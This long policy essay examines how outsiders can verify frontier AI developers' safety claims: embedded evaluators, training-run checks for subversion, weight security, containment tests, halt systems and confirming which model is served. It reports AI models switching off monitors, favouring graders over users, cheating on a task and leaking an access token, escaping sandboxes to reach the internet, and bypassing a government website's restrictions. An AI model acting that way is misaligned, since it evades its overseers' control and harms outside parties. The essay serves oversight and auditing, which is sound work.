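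Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. This restriction keeps rumours out of the report but gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to find in files.

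OpenAI may also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators described them publicly. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. This argument is weaker for findings about careless management, which attackers can't exploit directly.

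Critics think OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced the company to let them in.

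### Testing a stated claim

Even with good access, an evaluator who simply looks around a company may gain little more than impressions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore suggests building the work around specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This requires the company to commit to claims that could turn out to be false.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that, in Apollo's view, a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

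- Training didn't give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The claims support one another. Good test results could come from a model that recognised the tests, so evaluators also need to look at real use. A clean record in real use could mean that the monitors missed something, so evaluators also need to know whether the model's reasoning is readable and whether the monitors can recognise a plot in it. If the monitors can't, the evidence for the other claims is much weaker.

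The claim about training is the newest for outside evaluators, because a finished model contains little direct evidence of what its training rewarded. In the first stage of its assessment, Apollo Research will have access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It will also be able to question researchers. Apollo calls this kind of examination a training-run assessment, and would have it include the tasks and reward signals used in reinforcement learning.

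A hypothetical programming task might reward a model for finishing quickly, while a monitor slows it down by checking each command. An evaluator could first check the scoring code to see whether switching off the monitor would earn the model a higher reward. If so, the task creates an incentive for subversion, even if no model has exploited it. The evaluator would then search the records of the model's attempts for cases where it switched off the monitor, and compare their rewards with those of attempts where it left the monitor on. Higher rewards for subversion across many attempts would refute a claim that the task does not reward it.

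As a separate test, the evaluator could give the same new task to early and late checkpoints. If the model switched off the monitor in 1% of attempts early in training and 8% at the end, training was probably encouraging the behaviour, even if nobody could identify which training task was responsible. Apollo and OpenAI found a related trend in their earlier joint work. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This gives an evaluator good reason to look closely at what the graders reward, though it isn't subversion in itself.

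A fall in bad behaviour is hard to interpret when the developer has been penalising it. Suppose OpenAI noticed models switching off a monitor and began to penalise every case it caught. Visible cases might then fall because the models stopped, or because they learned to avoid detection. An evaluator could use OpenAI's records of such interventions to decide where to look for hidden misbehaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise proposes that evaluators analyse whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

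Evidence for the claim accumulates slowly. If the evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and finds no rewarded subversion, they can be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 0.1% of attempts. A run with 100 million attempts could still include about 100,000 cases. Searching for suspicious episodes is more efficient than reading at random, but it finds only what the evaluator thought to look for. The evaluator also has to know that OpenAI handed over records from the whole run, which hash commitments alone can't show.

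For that reason, it helps that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run at about the same time. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. A conclusion about OpenAI's training deserves more confidence if two teams reach it using different methods. But Apollo and METR both depend on OpenAI to choose and supply much of what they see.

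### What evaluators have found so far

None of OpenAI's four evaluators had published results from the new arrangements by early December 2026. Transluce was only due to start that month. The most substantial findings so far come from METR's work at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent about 28 person-weeks working there between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

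METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

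Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and a serious one for a company calling for a slowdown. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

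Anthropic's redaction rights in this assessment look broader than the ones it announced in October. METR describes a right to redact any non-public information, whereas the October announcement refers to narrow categories. The assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

A second document from METR gives better evidence of what access can achieve. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions' estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too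 high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was, though it wasn't false. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

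Embedding outsiders in a laboratory has also exposed security weaknesses. METR reports that earlier in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An outside test of the finished model wouldn't have revealed them.

### Access and evidence

A common objection is that giving evaluators access does not in itself produce evidence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, asks how anyone can ensure that the results are useful now that the main companies have promised access. A company could open its files to an evaluator who lacks the time or skill to interpret them, or the files might not answer the evaluator's question.

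In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found its evidence inadequate, even with access to additional non-public material. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because its own tests and the public record since the model's release suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any important field. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

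EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeating a test lets a second evaluator find the first one's mistakes. But this is difficult when the model is available only inside the company and the evidence is confidential, so the company would have to let in a second team or keep the materials for a later one.

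Chiodo puts more weight on access to people. He argues that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving none, because nobody can make use of that many. Von Arx similarly says that interviews help evaluators find out what they have missed. The redaction of evidence at OpenAI therefore mostly limits what the public can check, while the restricted list of contacts there can prevent the evaluator from learning about a problem at all.

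### Independence and numbers

Auditors who work alongside a company's staff can learn from them more easily but find it harder to criticise them. Chiodo imagines auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". She also expects companies to redact information for political and commercial reasons.

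*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, many of METR's people would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. He also says that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic's comparison with banking fails when the examiner and the bank disagree, because a bank can't dismiss a government examiner.

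METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million, so losing one company's cooperation wouldn't bankrupt it. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing and approves the staff. OpenAI's rules for all four organisations include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down.

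METR's record is probably better evidence than its policies that it hasn't been captured. It criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it disputed how the company had described its progress. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to do either. But these disagreements didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. A finding that threatened a profitable release would be a harder test, and no embedded evaluator has yet published one.

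Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to remove than their dependence on them for money. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download. If an American company stopped cooperating, METR could still test whatever that company sold to the public, but it could not examine training or internal use. Even an unpaid evaluator who wants to return next year therefore has some reason to be tactful. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure.

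Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Six auditors at Anthropic or OpenAI can't cover nearly that many roles. A claim-based assessment eases the shortage, because a small team can investigate one claim thoroughly, but the team still can't cover everything the company does. Few organisations have enough expertise, and one of them, METR, is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff can compare the two companies, but a blind spot in METR's methods would affect both.

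### How much assurance an audit provides

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of testing to years of inspection, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems over a limited time, much as in the better outside evaluations that companies already allowed. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and depend less on what it chooses to tell them. The highest level calls for continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

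Brundage and co-authors judged this highest level not yet feasible because reliable ways to rule out such deception still have to be developed. An embedded evaluator can compare documents, interview staff and repeat tests, which makes a lie harder to sustain. But if the company prepares false training records, or runs a second model on computers the evaluator doesn't know about, access to the official systems may not expose the deception. Ruling that out would also take a full chip count and recomputation, which isn't ready for frontier training runs.

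The current arrangements assume a company that is broadly honest but may be careless, overconfident or selective in what it publishes. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that checking such a company is useful.

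## How can a company's security claims be verified?

A company that says its models are secure may mean that outsiders can't steal the weights, or that models in training or testing can't reach systems they shouldn't. An auditor has to check these claims separately, because a company can succeed at one and fail at the other. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models attacked another company while running inside OpenAI's own systems, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented the attack.

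A failure to contain a model can also help a thief. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. The model published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, on a public page of the code-hosting site GitHub.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of theft use a scale introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The report defines each level by the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

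| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

Nobody can measure a level directly, because it is a prediction about attacks that mostly haven't happened. The report therefore recommends protective measures for each level, and an auditor can check whether a company has them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm of one of the co-authors, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights. A company that defends well against all but one of them could still lose its weights through that one. Level 5 is mostly a plan so far, and a first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard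 for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

The best public evidence about present security comes from a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same story as placing both below it. On either reading, skilled hackers working for a government could probably get in. But two unnamed people are weak evidence for a rating, and outsiders can't tell which protections the reviewers found missing. The companies evidently take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has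 hired from the CIA.

RAND's scale covers only the weights, so a company could reach level 5 and a rival could still copy much of its model's ability. The rival can do this through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that Chinese companies are using distillation to copy American models.

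### Ways of checking

The easiest check is to read the company's access records and system settings. If a company says that 40 people can copy its weights, an auditor can take the list of permissions straight from the system, count the names and compare them with the log of who opened the files. A pass shows that the settings matched the company's policy on that day. The check could miss a thief using a real employee's account, because the log entries would look normal, or a copy of the weights that the system doesn't track. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

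Reviews of a network's settings quickly become outdated. If engineers change the network's rules 20 times a week and each change has a one in 1,000 chance of opening a gap, the chance of a new gap is 2% after a week and 23% after a quarter. A company could keep a review useful for longer by giving the auditor a hash of its settings every day, so that the auditor could ask about any change.

In a penetration test, the company lets a team try to break in. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that those people couldn't get in with the time and permissions they had. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring lasted three weeks, whereas a foreign intelligence service could spend years on the same target. A failed attempt by a small private team is therefore reasonable evidence that a company meets level 3, but very weak evidence that it meets level 5.

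Penetration tests also become outdated when attackers improve, even if the company changes nothing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its model Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A system that passed a test by human experts in the spring would need to be tested again now.

Government testers could come closer to imitating a hostile state. Britain's AI Security Institute has sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes, but the reports concerned safeguards against misuse, not the theft of weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew on security rules in other US industries to design three systems of checks for AI developers. Only the system that the government would enforce includes independent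 government penetration tests and in-person inspections, and it is the only one they rate as highly secure. The other two rely on vulnerability scans, incident reports and periodic audits by an outside firm.

Physical inspection covers guards, locks, cables and the equipment in the racks. Its results stay valid longer than those of a software review because buildings change less often than network rules. But an inspector would probably miss a component that someone altered before delivery, and guards and locks don't stop an attacker who comes in over the network. If a company rents its chips, the inspector would also need the cloud provider's permission.

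To test containment, a tester starts inside the sealed environment, with the same permissions as a model in training, and tries to reach the internet or another computing job. A pass shows that the routes the tester tried were closed, but others may be open. A change to the network can immediately invalidate the result, so a company should repeat the test automatically and after every change.

Incident records are hardest to interpret when they are empty, because the company may have had no incidents or may have monitored poorly. Outsiders' records can show which is true, as Hugging Face's did in July. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. An auditor should therefore collect reports from victims, cloud providers and employees, then look for each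 one in the company's records. An incident missing from those records would reveal more than a long list of reported ones, although even a perfect match covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

### OpenAI's account of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is specific enough for an auditor to test. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

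OpenAI puts three barriers around a model in training: a sandbox that limits what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet.

To confirm this, an auditor would need a list of every cluster that trains frontier models, the current settings at each boundary and a record of the traffic that crossed it. The auditor should also run tests from inside, because someone who reads only the written rules can miss gaps in how the network enforces them. On 20 September, before OpenAI had finished rebuilding its defences, a model in a restricted training environment found such a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers.

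The auditor should also check which stages of a model's development and use the claim covers. Once OpenAI's staff begin using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. "Training without internet access" can therefore be true of a model that is online every day. For internal deployment, OpenAI relies much more on alignment tests and monitoring.

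**OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment of its training environment.** OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. These findings are good evidence that the tests are serious, but they also suggest that engineers had overlooked quite a lot and that more weaknesses may remain.

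An auditor would need the dates of the tests, the versions of the models that ran them, every finding, and proof that OpenAI repeated each successful attack after fixing the weakness. The tests must also run on the same setup as real training. The auditor could also plant weaknesses in a copy of the environment without telling the testing team. If the models found all ten planted weaknesses, the auditor could be 95% confident only that they would find at least 74% of weaknesses like those (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. A misaligned model might also hide an attack route it could use later, so it would help to have another developer's model run some of the tests.

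**A halt order stops a job's output within 35 seconds.** OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks for permission and blocks the request. The delay occurs because that software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research jobs get no output until it returns.

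This claim is the easiest of the three to test. An auditor could pick running jobs at random, order them to stop without warning and time the last output on a separate clock. If 59 out of 59 stopped in time, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the jobs on the list would too. The auditor should also switch Control Room off during a drill, and compare Control Room's list of jobs with the full ledger of chip-hours to look for jobs missing from the list. The claim covers only the model's output, so it leaves open what happens to programs that an agent has already started.

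The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automatic monitor initiates the stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timing of the September incident. An alert came about 12 minutes after the model's first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster halt system would have shortened only the last step. OpenAI now says that monitors stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, so a drill should start with a harmless simulated escape and time the whole sequence.

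OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set slower targets in August for less clear-cut alarms. The company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the job, so a job could run for an hour after detection even if both targets were met.

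OpenAI also says that it monitors all use of its frontier models in research. In August it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If the ledger showed 50 million chip-hours of monitored inference, an auditor would expect about 10 million chip-hours of monitoring and would want an explanation for a figure of one million. This comparison is rough because the percentage varies between workloads. Outsiders can't make it yet because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, OpenAI hasn't said what share of its compute it monitors.

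### The exposure that verification creates

Every check described so far gives someone new a way to see into the company that a spy could exploit. An evaluator's account can be stolen like anyone else's. A sensor is another device to protect, and a traffic recorder leaves the company with a large new archive.

The information evaluators collect is probably a bigger security risk than their new accounts. If 2,000 employees already have similar access, six evaluators add 0.3% to the number of targets. But a penetration tester's report lists the company's weak points, and an organisation such as METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, could end up holding secrets from each. A state might find the evaluator's offices easier to break into than either company's.

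RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods that make models better. Evaluators learn most from talking to staff and watching them work, so their most useful access also exposes these methods.

To protect secrets, evaluators usually read sensitive files in a room in the company's building, on a computer with no outside connection. Only written notes leave the room, after someone has checked them for secrets. Hash commitments made earlier help the evaluator detect files altered for the visit. The isolated clusters proposed for recomputation apply the same idea to whole training jobs.

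Keeping the evaluator's work in an isolated room and checking their notes makes theft harder but slows the work. An evaluator who wanted to use AI models to read long transcripts, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident, would need chips and a copy of a capable model inside the room. A second team can't easily repeat the analysis elsewhere. Whoever checks the notes can hold back an embarrassing finding by calling it a secret, so the evaluator needs the right to say publicly that this has happened. METR has that right at Anthropic.

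Companies can reduce the exposure in cheaper ways. They can give an evaluator access to one system for one day instead of a permanent account, much as OpenAI has cut its own standing privileges. They can choose less detailed sensors, such as building meters. They can also divide the work so that the people who test the network never see the weights. If they divide it too finely, an evaluator who sees only one part may not notice that two harmless-looking weaknesses are dangerous together.

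Vetting the evaluators would help too, and Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's personnel checks as well as its penetration testers. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further, arguing that the U.S. government should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their argument is strongest for levels 4 and 5, where a private auditor can't realistically imitate the attacker. An ordinary auditor with good access would be enough to find an unknown copy of the weights or a halt system that fails in a drill.

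## How can anyone confirm which model is in use?

A safety test covers one particular set of weights, and a company can keep those weights secure while its customers or staff use different ones. This isn't necessarily dishonest. A company might test a model in September, train it for three more weeks to address complaints, and release the result in October under the same name. Or it might serve a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to fewer digits, to reduce running costs. These changes may be harmless, but the September test doesn't show whether they are.

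One of Amodo's examples of what verification could prove is that the model running on certain chips, perhaps for internal AI research, is a specific model that has passed certain tests. A verifier has to show that the tested model is the one on the servers, and that it produces the answers people receive. A government that had to approve releases would need the same evidence, or it could approve one model while the public used another.

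### From the test to a served answer

Evidence collection has to begin during the test, when the evaluator records a hash of the model's weights, along with the instructions, tools and settings. An evaluator who can reach the model only over the internet can't compute the hash, and the company could supply the hash of one model while another answers the questions. To rule that out, the evaluator can watch the company hash and load the weights file, or have a trusted computer reproduce some of the test answers from that file.

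When the company puts the model into service, each server signs an attestation that includes the hash of the weights it loaded. If this hash matches the one from September, the server started with the tested weights. Attestations cover only the servers that report, and only the moment of loading, so the verifier also needs to check the service's answers.

For each request, the company keeps the prompt, the settings, the answer and the hash of the model it says it used. It gives the verifier a hash of this record. The verifier later picks some records at random, and a trusted computer runs the September weights on the same prompts.

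A language model normally chooses each token partly by chance, so two runs of the same model can give different answers. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of this variation by making the provider and the verifier use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices. If the provider is honest, the remaining differences should be small and caused by rounding. In trials, the method was good at detecting compressed weights, simulated software bugs and errors in how the provider chose tokens.

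Other methods compare a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and may need only a few tokens to do so. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could write an answer with one model, then run the approved model over the finished text to get a matching fingerprint. Sharing the seed makes this much harder, because the other model would soon choose a token that the approved model wouldn't have chosen with that seed.

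A failed check doesn't always mean the company cheated. Under the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a company fails outright if it can't produce a record or the record doesn't match its hash. If the recomputed answer is different, someone has to investigate, because the company may have used another model or recorded false settings, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned.

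### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders can do a weaker check without the company's cooperation by asking a public interface the same questions many times and comparing the pattern of answers with a reference. Models' answers follow recognisable patterns. When asked for a random number, for example, each model tends to favour particular numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such one-token answers to identify models.

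*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, services that pass customers' requests on to a model. The researchers stored reference answers for 16 models. In each audit, they sent five questions 50 times each (250 requests) and combined the results into one p-value, the probability of seeing answers that differ at least as much from the reference if the relay is serving the model it claims to. They tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another and repeated each audit 1,000 times.

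The method separated honest services from substitutes in all 240 pairs, even when both models came from the same family. The hardest substitution to detect was the model hy3 answering in place of glm-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. That is fairly strong evidence from one audit, but an auditor who raised an alarm at 0.005 and tested 16 honest services every week would get about four false alarms a year (16 × 52 × 0.005).

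Those trials replaced every answer, but a company could replace only some. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a substitute that handled 10% of requests. Detection took a few hundred requests, which cost less than a dollar, and a few minutes of computing on a chip. To allow for the many legitimate ways of serving the same model, the method first adjusts for how random the answers are overall, then counts those that still look unusual. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest services in the trial, which covered two model families.

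All of these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. If only the developer serves a model, an outsider has no independent copy to compare it with. An evaluator could instead collect reference answers during the safety test and repeat the questions after release. Matching answers would make a complete swap unlikely, unless the company recognised the questions and sent only those to the tested model.

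### What a matching hash doesn't show

A model with the same weights can behave very differently depending on its standing instructions, the tools it is connected to and the classifiers the company uses to block dangerous requests. These are usually separate from the weights file, so the company could switch off a classifier without changing the file's hash.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering is also a setting. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers checking whether customers receive the reasoning effort they bought. For safety, too much reasoning could be the bigger problem, because a model that seemed harmless with little reasoning may be more capable with a lot of it.

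Fine-tuning changes the hash if it alters the original weights, although the verifier can't tell from the mismatch how much the model's behaviour has changed. But some fine-tuning leaves the original weights intact and stores the changes in a small add-on file. If a server reports only the hash of the main file, the verifier won't notice the add-on.

The obvious remedy is to hash everything that affects the model's behaviour. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests requiring companies to commit to the scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools, as well as to the weights. But companies change this software often, and requiring a full safety test after every change in wording would be impractical.

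The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests retesting models after significant changes. Its examples include new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, longer context windows (which let a model read more text at once) and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It also recommends retesting when outside developments make existing models more capable, as new agent software might. Every hash would then still match, but the old test result would be out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for this by treating a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

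Different customers may also get different safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI offers greater capabilities to vetted security experts through its Daybreak programme and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind programme. An auditor would have to ask which versions a test report covers.

### Models that only staff can use

Outsiders can't question a model that has no public interface, and a company may use one for months before releasing it, or never release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives limited reassurance about such models, because OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to externally deployed models but to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

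Continuous access for outside assessors would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that these assessors examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that they publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports could still leave the public a few months behind, so the assessors also need a way to raise urgent problems sooner.

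A verifier can also use hashes and recomputation inside a company, but has to sample internal traffic separately. Suppose a company handles a billion requests a day, a million of them from staff, and an untested model answers 1% of the staff requests. A random sample of 300 staff requests has a 95% chance of including at least one that the model answered. Sampling from all the company's traffic would take about 300,000 requests for the same chance.

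The verifier would then compare the models in the sample with a list of those approved for internal use. This check covers only requests that the company records, so it would miss a hidden server.

### Checking a delay before internal use

Some pacing proposals would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei, as discussed earlier, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A verifier would first have to establish when the waiting period began.

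The company could give the verifier a hash of the finished weights, and the waiting period would start when the verifier received it. If the company tried to start the wait early by submitting the hash of an unfinished model on 1 March, then kept training until 1 April, the weights it used in May would not match that hash, so the attempt would fail. The rule would need to say how much later training requires a new wait, because otherwise even a small repair would restart it.

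An auditor would then search the company's records for the new model. In the log that Dean and Larsen propose, each entry for internal inference lists the model, the account that used it and any AI research jobs it launched. The company would be allowed to use the model for a safety test but not to write code for a capabilities experiment.

Their log entry for a research job lists the job's code and data but has no field for a model. A researcher could load the new weights inside an ordinary research script, and the auditor might have to read the code to notice. Recording the hash of every set of weights that a job loads would make this much easier to detect.

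The auditor also needs to account for all the company's chips, as Lifland argues, because the restricted model could be running on any that the log leaves out. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each could hold the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B. At a company with 100,000 chips, those 16 chips would be 0.016% of the total, much too small a share for anyone to detect with a realistic ledger.

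A copy on two servers could help only a small team. If the company wanted all its researchers to use the new model, it would need many more chips, which would leave much clearer evidence. A full account of compute is therefore a good way to rule out widespread use during the delay. Controls on who can copy the weights are probably a better defence against a small hidden copy, because someone has to obtain the weights before running them on an unlisted server.

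### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's account of 18 November describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad intentions in its reasoning. It tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also sets up the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

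Public release requires more tests, including automated attacks on the most advanced models, and OpenAI publishes the results. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers and reviews warnings from while staff were using them.

OpenAI wants companies to present evidence even earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits it will be difficult for AI to match the rigour of those industries.

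An auditor could easily check whether a review came before the use it was meant to authorise. If OpenAI approved a model on 3 November but the log shows staff using the same weights for ordinary work on 1 November, the review was late. The auditor could also compare hashes to confirm that staff received the version OpenAI had reviewed.

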